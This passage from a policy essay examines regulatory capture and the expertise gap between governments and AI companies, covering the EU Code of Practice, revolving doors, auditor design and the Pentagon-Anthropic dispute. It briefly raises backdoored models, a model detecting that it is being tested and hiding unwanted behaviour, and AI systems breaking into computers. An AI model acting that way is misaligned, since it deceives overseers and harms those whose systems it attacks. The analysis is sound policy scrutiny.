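Defenders of the forums say they build a shared vocabulary and trust. EJIL: Talk! describes the Dialogue as a place where governments can compare approaches to regulation and make some of them compatible. This argument has some merit, because if governments define "serious incident" the same way, a developer can't easily report an event in one country and claim in another that it doesn't qualify. And if Collins and Evans are right that people learn a field's language by talking with those who practise it, officials need regular contact with engineers.

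Two days a year is not regular contact, however. Trust is useful between governments that want to negotiate together, because each has to believe that the others won't make a separate deal. Trust in the companies is less clearly useful, because an official who knows a developer's staff from conferences may find it easier to phone them in an emergency but may also find it harder to ask them for proof.

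The critics therefore seem mostly right about negotiation, even if the forums are worth having for other reasons. A ministry with two AI specialists can't send them to many meetings without neglecting its own work. It would probably learn more about bargaining from an experienced adviser who worked in its office for three years, as the lawyers in that state solicitor's office did.

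## When governments learn from the companies they regulate

A ministry without its own experienced adviser will often ask the companies instead. Dickinson points out that officials who recognise their ignorance look for people who know more, and that in AI those people mostly work for firms with an interest in the answer.

Relying on companies for information can lead governments to write rules that favor them, even if nobody takes a bribe. Suppose a company runs ten safety tests on a model, and the model fails three. The company sends officials only the seven good results. Every document is genuine, but an official who doesn't know about the other three tests will think the model is safer than it is. Von Knebel calls this information capture in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, and adds that companies can also overwhelm officials with more material than they can assess.

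Companies also influence which questions governments ask. Von Knebel gives the example of an expert group that wrote ethical guidelines on AI for the EU. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists. The group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision".

Officials might ask professors for a second opinion, but AI companies pay for doctoral programmes, joint appointments and even conferences on the harms of algorithms, according to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026). The money doesn't have to change anyone's mind to have influence. A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said companies can support people who already agree with them.

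### What experts said in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Thirteen were with people from the US Congress, universities, think tanks and similar organisations, and four were with Europeans at think tanks. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. These are some of the channels of influence they named most often:

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
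|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling policymakers that regulation would help China win an AI arms race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Managing information | 9 | OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Suggesting that only people who build AI understand it |

The researchers showed the interviewees a list of channels and asked which ones mattered most. The numbers therefore reflect which channels informed outsiders found plausible, not how much any channel changed policy. No one from the companies was interviewed, so the companies had no chance to disagree.

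Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The researchers use "capture" only when industry influence leads to policy that harms the public interest, so a company that persuades a government to adopt a good rule hasn't captured it. Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which is the usual accusation when an AI company asks for regulation.

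In 2024, only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were an important channel of influence, but that finding is out of date. Birhane and colleagues describe a new political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Birhane and colleagues also looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common were shaping the public debate and evading existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. This shows how varied the companies' tactics are, but the researchers say they did not measure how much capture occurs. News articles are a poor place to look for selective disclosure, because a journalist can't report on a test result that nobody outside the company has heard of.

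### Who wrote Europe's Code of Practice

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice is better evidence, because anyone can compare the drafts. The AI Act sets general duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, and the Code explains how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary.

In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Nearly 400 organisations took part, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and many of their sources are anonymous, but their account is detailed.

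Developers got separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited. The other 350 or so organisations couldn't attend and, according to sources, never received the promised minutes. In their own meetings, these organisations couldn't unmute themselves and had to submit questions in advance and vote on them. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. Civil society groups got one separate workshop, after the third draft, where they heard that only minor changes were still possible.

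Google complained, correctly, that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers, but a company in a workshop with about 30 others can say far more than a charity in a meeting with hundreds. The Commission denied that technology companies had more access (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). In June 2025, shortly before the Code was finished, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

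Corporate Europe Observatory found these changes between the second draft, from December 2024, and the third, from March 2025:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A risk that developers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
| Datasets obtained from others | Check them for copyright problems | Make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information |
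| Uses that infringe copyright | Prohibit them | Make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk |

In confidential papers to EU governments, Google and Microsoft had used identical words to ask for the change on discrimination. The experts explained in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had concentrated on simplifying and clarifying the text.

Lobbying probably had some effect, since the companies got much of what they had asked for. But the Commission was also keen to cut regulation. In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The US government also sent a letter complaining about the Code, but news of it came only at the end of April, too late to explain the third draft.

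The industry wasn't satisfied either. Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, said in the spring of 2025 that the drafting had gone off track early. Meta refused to sign the final Code. The Commission and the member states approved it in August, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*.

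Even drafters who understood AI perfectly would have needed the companies to sign the Code, so the experts' ignorance may not have been the main problem. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code was "going to be a joke" if the companies didn't sign it.

However, the closed workshops made it harder for governments to check what developers told them. Consulting developers separately made sense, since they know which tests are practical. But if a developer says in a closed room that a test is impossible, no outside engineer can object. Publishing the minutes would have helped. Von Knebel describes two Peruvian regulators that go further by publishing the comments they receive on a draft rule and their reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

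The Commission also hired consultants to support the drafting, and two campaign groups complained about them to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. One of the consultants, Wavestone, helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. Summarising hundreds of comments gives consultants a lot of influence over what busy drafters read. But ties like Wavestone's don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, and nobody has shown that the summaries were slanted.

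A member of the European Parliament also pointed out that the AI Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on how much energy their models use, but the Code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If so, a mistake or concession in one clause can survive because nobody wants to reject the whole Code. *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) records that the ombudsman closed the inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data.

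### The standards committee

Companies have an even more direct role in writing the technical standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a committee called JTC 21. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members, 55% of them from companies or consultancies.

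The committee once held a plenary meeting at Microsoft's Dublin office, as the European Commission (2025) confirmed, although a university hosted the next one. The venue probably matters less than the time the work takes. About 200 people registered for a four-day meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses were represented, but a large company can more easily spare an engineer for years of such meetings.

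Delays make this worse. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked for a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts before the wider working groups commented on them. This was a sensible way to save time, but it favoured those who had been able to attend earlier meetings.

The European Ombudsman received a complaint that the committee's members, their interests and its minutes were not public. The complaint seems fair, because an engineer's claim that a requirement is impractical is hard to weigh without knowing who pays the engineer. The Ombudsman found no maladministration, partly because the Commission reviews the finished standards before approving them, but still asked for more openness in November 2026 (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's review also depends on having staff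 who can recognise a weak standard.

### Changing sides

People move between governments and AI companies in both directions. Jade Leung went from OpenAI to the UK institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US testing centre, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the UK institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year.

Some moves from government to AI companies look worse than others. According to Wei and colleagues, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a co-founder of the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have helped it. They also mention that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, joined Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

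People can also work for both sides at once. In 2026 the Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe its AI envoy while he chaired the supervisory board of Siemens, which had helped to roll back the AI Act weeks earlier (Stan, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*). Siemens isn't a frontier developer, but it has a large stake in how Europe regulates AI. In September the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the appointment. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, says the Commission had still not answered a June letter from four campaign groups.

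Governments have good reason to let people move between the public sector and the companies. The British institute could hardly have become so skilled without hiring from the companies, and researchers might not join if they could never go back to industry. Von Knebel cites studies in which firms preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, perhaps because toughness is a sign of competence. An official who hopes for a job in industry may therefore have a reason to learn the subject properly.

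Von Knebel also cites less reassuring evidence that commissioners who later took jobs in industry became more supportive of it during their last year in office. A long ban on taking such jobs would deal with this, but would also put off good candidates. Governments may do better to require officials to report job talks early, and then take them off any work involving that company. The evidence also suggests that governments should pay particular attention to officials' last year in office.

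Specialists from industry may also bring its assumptions with them. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that technical experts in congressional offices make the most extreme kinds of regulation less likely. That could be regulatory capture, or the experts could have noticed that some proposals wouldn't work. Having colleagues who learned the subject outside the industry would help.

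### When banks measured their own risk

Governments have relied on companies to check themselves before, for example under Basel II, a 2004 international agreement on bank regulation. Banks have to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Under the standard method, a bank that lends €100 million to ordinary companies needs at least €8 million in capital. Basel II let large banks calculate the risk with their own models, subject to the regulator's approval. If a bank calculated that the loans were half as risky, it needed only €4 million.

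There was a good reason for doing this, since banks knew their borrowers better than regulators did. But it also rewarded banks for underestimating risk. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, the economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks and found that loans assessed with the banks' own models defaulted more often than the models predicted. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had told the regulator.

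Britain's Northern Rock got permission to use its own models in June 2007, raised its dividend by 30% in July and needed emergency help from the Bank of England in September. It failed mainly because it could no longer borrow, and a better model of its loans might not have prevented that. Basel II can't explain the American crisis either, since most American banks had not yet adopted it.

Frontier developers are in a similar position to the banks when their own tests determine which safeguards a model needs. A company that finds a dangerous ability faces extra expense and delay, so it has a reason to test less thoroughly.

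Governments are in a weaker position with AI than with banks. Loans go bad often enough for economists to compare thousands of predictions with what happened, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. Bank regulators also had a standard method for measuring risk, and in 2017 they agreed that a bank could not use its own models to bring its total risk figure below 72.5% of what that method gives. Governments have no standard measure of AI risk that could serve as a similar floor.

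### When Boeing's staff worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers to carry out checks on its behalf. Boeing paid its authorised employees, but they were supposed to represent the FAA when they certified a plane.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

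A congressional investigation found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to react to the software in a simulator, a delay that could be catastrophic in a real plane. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this test, but the FAA did not. The FAA had plenty of engineers who could have understood the result, but it lacked the information that Boeing held.

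Von Knebel blames Boeing's lobbying for the right to certify itself, and says the FAA came to depend on manufacturers' fees. The claim about fees is doubtful, because the FAA gets most of its money from taxes on air travel and from Congress. A regulator can therefore depend on a company for information even when its funding comes from elsewhere.

Regulating Boeing was in some ways easier than regulating AI companies. The FAA had detailed standards based on decades of accidents, and it could refuse to certify a plane, whereas the British and American AI testers can't block a release. American air travel became extremely safe while manufacturers were doing many of the checks, so the 737 MAX is a better argument against poorly supervised delegation than against all delegation. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

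### Private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed handing much of the work to private regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) the proposal works like this:

1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm.
2. It licenses private firms that can show they know how to achieve them.
3. Every AI company has to choose one of these firms as its regulator and pay for the service.
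4. The government checks the private regulators and takes away the licences of those that fail.

A private regulator could pay its engineers what the companies pay, and it could change its methods without waiting for a new law. But its customers would be the companies it regulates, so it might compete for them by being lenient. Credit rating agencies were in a similar position, because the companies that issued bonds usually paid the agencies to rate them. Von Knebel writes that the US government gave a few agencies an official status that kept competitors out, and that the resulting oligopoly contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

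Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this, which works if the government can measure results. It could do so for frequent harms, such as accidents involving driverless cars, but this is much harder for rare disasters. Suppose the chance of a disaster each year is 2% under a lax regulator and 0.2% under a strict one. The lax regulator would still have a 90% chance of going five years without a disaster, compared with 99% for the strict one. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires the kind of expertise that the proposal was supposed to let it buy.

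*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary system of private regulation, in which developers that join get some protection from lawsuits. It accepts that companies can capture a regulator without any corruption, but warns that other groups, such as teachers, doctors and lawyers, might also press a government regulator to protect them from competition with AI. This concern is reasonable, but a private regulator funded by fees from AI companies would be more exposed to pressure from those companies.

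### Auditors

An independent auditor has a narrower job than a private regulator, since it only checks whether a company meets rules that somebody else has set. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Even unpaid investigators can depend on the company. METR and Redwood Research, for example, depended on OpenAI for computing credits and access.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how governments could get more accurate information about the companies they regulate. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported that the factories met the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe how they changed this system for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund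 and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a government could assign the auditors. The UK institute or the US testing centre could then repeat a sample of the tests, which would cost far less than testing everything itself. The auditors would need access to the same version of the model that the company tested. Far fewer people can audit a frontier model than can measure smoke, so random assignment might also mean choosing from a very short list.

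The EU's Code of Practice already calls for developers of the riskiest models to use independent evaluators. But it makes exceptions for a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception may be realistic, but it allows companies to forgo independent evaluation when there is a shortage of evaluators.

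### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act provides for a panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The Commission chooses and pays them, and they must declare their interests publicly. They can alert the AI Office to dangerous models and ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

This is the best of the three remedies on payment, because the experts don't need an AI company's goodwill for their next contract. They can also obtain facts held by companies, though only through the Commission. But the independence rule excludes the people who currently build frontier models and know them best. The panel can partly make up for this by questioning those people without giving them a seat.

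Checking the panel is harder. Outsiders can read the members' declarations, but they can't judge an alert that rests on confidential documents. The Commission decides how to respond to an alert, so it could ignore a good one for political reasons. Publishing the alerts after a delay, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, would let other scientists judge the panel's advice and the Commission's response.

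## What happened when governments bargained with AI companies

Even a government with good advisers has to get companies to agree to something. The United States has bargained with frontier developers in three well-documented cases. In 2023 the White House collected voluntary promises, in early 2026 the Pentagon tried to impose a contract term on Anthropic, and in September 2026 President Trump asked the industry to police itself. Better-informed officials would probably have got more out of the 2023 promises, but it is much less clear that they would have changed what happened in 2026.

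### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration wanted safeguards quickly, and Congress had passed no law on frontier AI that it could enforce. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangers, with outside testers as well as their own
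- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and can't do
- research the risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies presumably wanted to look responsible and to influence what governments expected of them. They knew how they tested their models and protected the weights, while the White House didn't yet have a testing centre that could find out. The White House could offer publicity and hint at regulation, but it couldn't punish a company that broke its promises.

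The result was a three-page document. The first version covered only models more powerful than any released by the day the companies signed it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Neither version made anyone responsible for checking whether the companies complied.

### How the companies scored

Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole group settled the disagreements.

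| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Every company described what its models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

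A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and they have good reason to withhold security details that could help attackers. High scores can also mislead. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they got full marks by default for labelling such content. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the companies had done anything they wouldn't have done without the promises.

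Officials who knew more about AI could have written a better document. Someone familiar with how developers guard their model weights might have asked for particular security measures, and anyone who had thought about enforcement would have wanted more than a general promise to protect children. But the worst omission, a requirement to report progress, had little to do with AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should have to report what they have done six months after making such a commitment, which would be an equally good idea in other industries.

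The points for sharing information are better evidence that expertise matters. OpenAI and Anthropic earned them by agreeing to let the US testing centre examine their models. The White House had asked for information in 2023, but these companies began sharing the most useful kind after the government had hired people who could use it.

### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what went wrong after that.

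Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human deciding. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic said Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions. It also argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans. The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, decides how to fight within the law. Its negotiator, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, it's easy to see why a general would object. Thayer (2026) sides with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's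 Ruling*, arguing that a vital supplier creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he might designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The judge in California later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

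Anthropic refused and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on non-military work. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Anthropic expected the measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stayed in force. But the government still wanted its models. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic announced Mythos, and senior White House officials were soon discussing with Amodei how to work together on it. Like the car makers in Mexico, Anthropic regained some bargaining power because it had something new to offer.

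Anthropic and the Pentagon never reached an agreement. If they had agreed to keep the two limits, Anthropic would have had to trust the Pentagon to respect them, because the company can't see what the military asks Claude to do and has no technical means of enforcing its terms.

### The missing back door

The Pentagon's whole justification for the designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain back doors.

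Anthropic gave the court evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once it has supplied it to the Pentagon, and the government didn't rebut that evidence. Changing the model requires training a new one to replace it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government eventually backed away from the claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

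The Pentagon had people who could have told Michael this, including some who had tested and approved the models he was writing about. Its regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence before such a designation, but the memo came from the official who had been negotiating the contract. As with the surveillance that Snowden exposed, the people making the decision either didn't ask the government's own specialists or didn't listen to them.

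Michael's wider worry was reasonable. A developer could train unwanted behaviour into its next model, and testers might miss it, especially if the model detects that it is being tested. But the risk would be the same with a model from OpenAI or Google.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
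|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence purchasing law from 2010 | A supply-chain security law from 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Anyone manipulating a product so as to deny its use, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

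Much of the conflict between the courts comes from the different laws they applied, and the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower one. But the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, which determines whether the Pentagon violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's answer to the point about back doors, which was that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

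Every developer trains its own models, so the Pentagon could use this reasoning against any of them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The ruling therefore strengthens the government's position in future negotiations, whether or not its officials understand the technology. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

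The dispute isn't over. WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026) reports that the California court had already provisionally blocked the government's measures in March, and that the administration then took steps to let federal employees and contractors keep using Claude. The designation under the 2018 law still stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear that case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The judges had not decided when he wrote on 20 November.

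Better technical knowledge would have kept the claim about back doors out of the memo. It probably wouldn't have prevented the designation, which survived on appeal without that claim. It also wouldn't have settled the original argument, because Hegseth would still have objected to a supplier with a veto even if both sides had agreed on exactly how often Claude makes mistakes. He also had a president who agreed with him, a broadly worded law and another supplier ready.

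### A "morally binding" pact

A few months later the government asked for much less. On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI systems had repeatedly broken into other organisations' computers, Trump invited the industry's leaders to lunch. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that he signed a voluntary pact with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to:

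- control and monitor what their models can do
- have an independent outside auditor assess whether those controls work
- set up a committee of the company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports

Trump wanted to calm public fears about AI without slowing it down. The companies wanted the public to accept their data centres, and Trump said they had agreed to give more money to local schools or help reduce energy costs. The companies differed on safety. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace, and said after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

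Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised, or had promised it before. The outside auditor is an improvement on 2023, but the auditor's reports go to the company's own board. If each company also chooses and pays its auditor, the experience of the factories in Gujarat suggests that the reports will be too favorable.

Trump called the pact "morally binding". He said he would soon name someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort. On 8 November ABC News reported that his administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

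President Trump defended self-policing with a version of the argument from ignorance. He told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But the US testing centre was already testing models, and Trump's executive order in June had called for more tests. He could have asked the companies to send the auditors' reports to the centre.

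Trump's administration also had plenty of leverage, since it had shown in June that it could take a company's newest models off the market. He gave much of that leverage away on the day of the lunch by promising never to "stifle the growth" of AI. He described it as a race with China with no second place, and he thought the United States was well ahead. The companies had little reason to offer more, since Trump opposed new federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked.

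Rivalry with China and a lack of political will therefore explain this pact better than ignorance does. Ignorance may have mattered more in Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive". Legislators who can't keep up with the technology will struggle to decide what a law should require, though Congress can leave the details to an agency.

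In the pact's defence, a voluntary agreement can be in place years before a law, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called this one "a start". According to the text, its steps might later become law. The 2023 commitments also led to little at first, but later agreements let government testers find serious flaws. This pact could be followed by similar progress if the government assigned someone to read the audits and provided enough money to do it properly.

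### Should expertise or authority come first?

Some people conclude from cases like these that governments should build expertise before they take on more power. Whittlestone and Clark would start with measurement, and the Pentagon's memo supports their case. The department used its enormous power over a supplier on the basis of a technical claim that it later had to abandon.

Others would start with the law. Alex Pascal, who runs a centre for the study of the internet and society at Harvard, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. On this view, the September pact shows that expertise can go unused when it has no authority behind it. The testing centre knew how to examine the models, but the administration announced no role for it.

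Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call for a new expert agency. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, and also on competition and personal data protection, because AI companies depend on data and cloud services that Congress never properly regulated.

They use "regulatory debt" to mean what builds up when a government keeps using old laws for purposes those laws weren't written for. Their example is June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next model. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Outsiders can't easily tell what either side gave up or what rule the next company should expect to follow. The Pentagon's use of a supply-chain law to win a contract dispute looks like another example.

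Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a different kind of body, modelled on FINRA, through which the American securities industry oversees its own brokers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea. Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Such a body might attract good testers. But Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces securities laws that go back almost a century and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress has not created comparable laws or a supervising agency for frontier AI. The campaign group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with those laws and that supervision.

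A government agency would have problems too, because Congress might need years to create it and would then have to find it more money than the testing centre has ever had. Under the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling, a president could also dismiss the agency's head at will. The agency might do no more than the testing centre does now if the president opposed regulation, or target a particular company if the president held a grudge against it.

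But a law can make a government explain itself even when its officials aren't independent. The public knows how weak the claim about back doors was because Anthropic could sue and the Pentagon had to show a judge its reasons. Nobody could sue over the September pact, which was only a moral obligation, so no similar disclosure followed. If Congress required an agency to publish its reasons and companies to submit their test results, both sides would have to disclose information they now have little reason to share.

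The United States, then, seems to need authority more urgently than expertise. It already has some capable testers and could afford to hire more, but it can't make a frontier developer show them anything before a release. Denmark seems to have more use for expertise, because it can train people to judge what it is offered, while no Danish law could make an American company hand over an unreleased model.

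Ramzanali and Lenhart report that a new Illinois law will soon require frontier AI developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will start designating and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks. A state needs much less expertise to recognise a bad auditor than to audit OpenAI itself.
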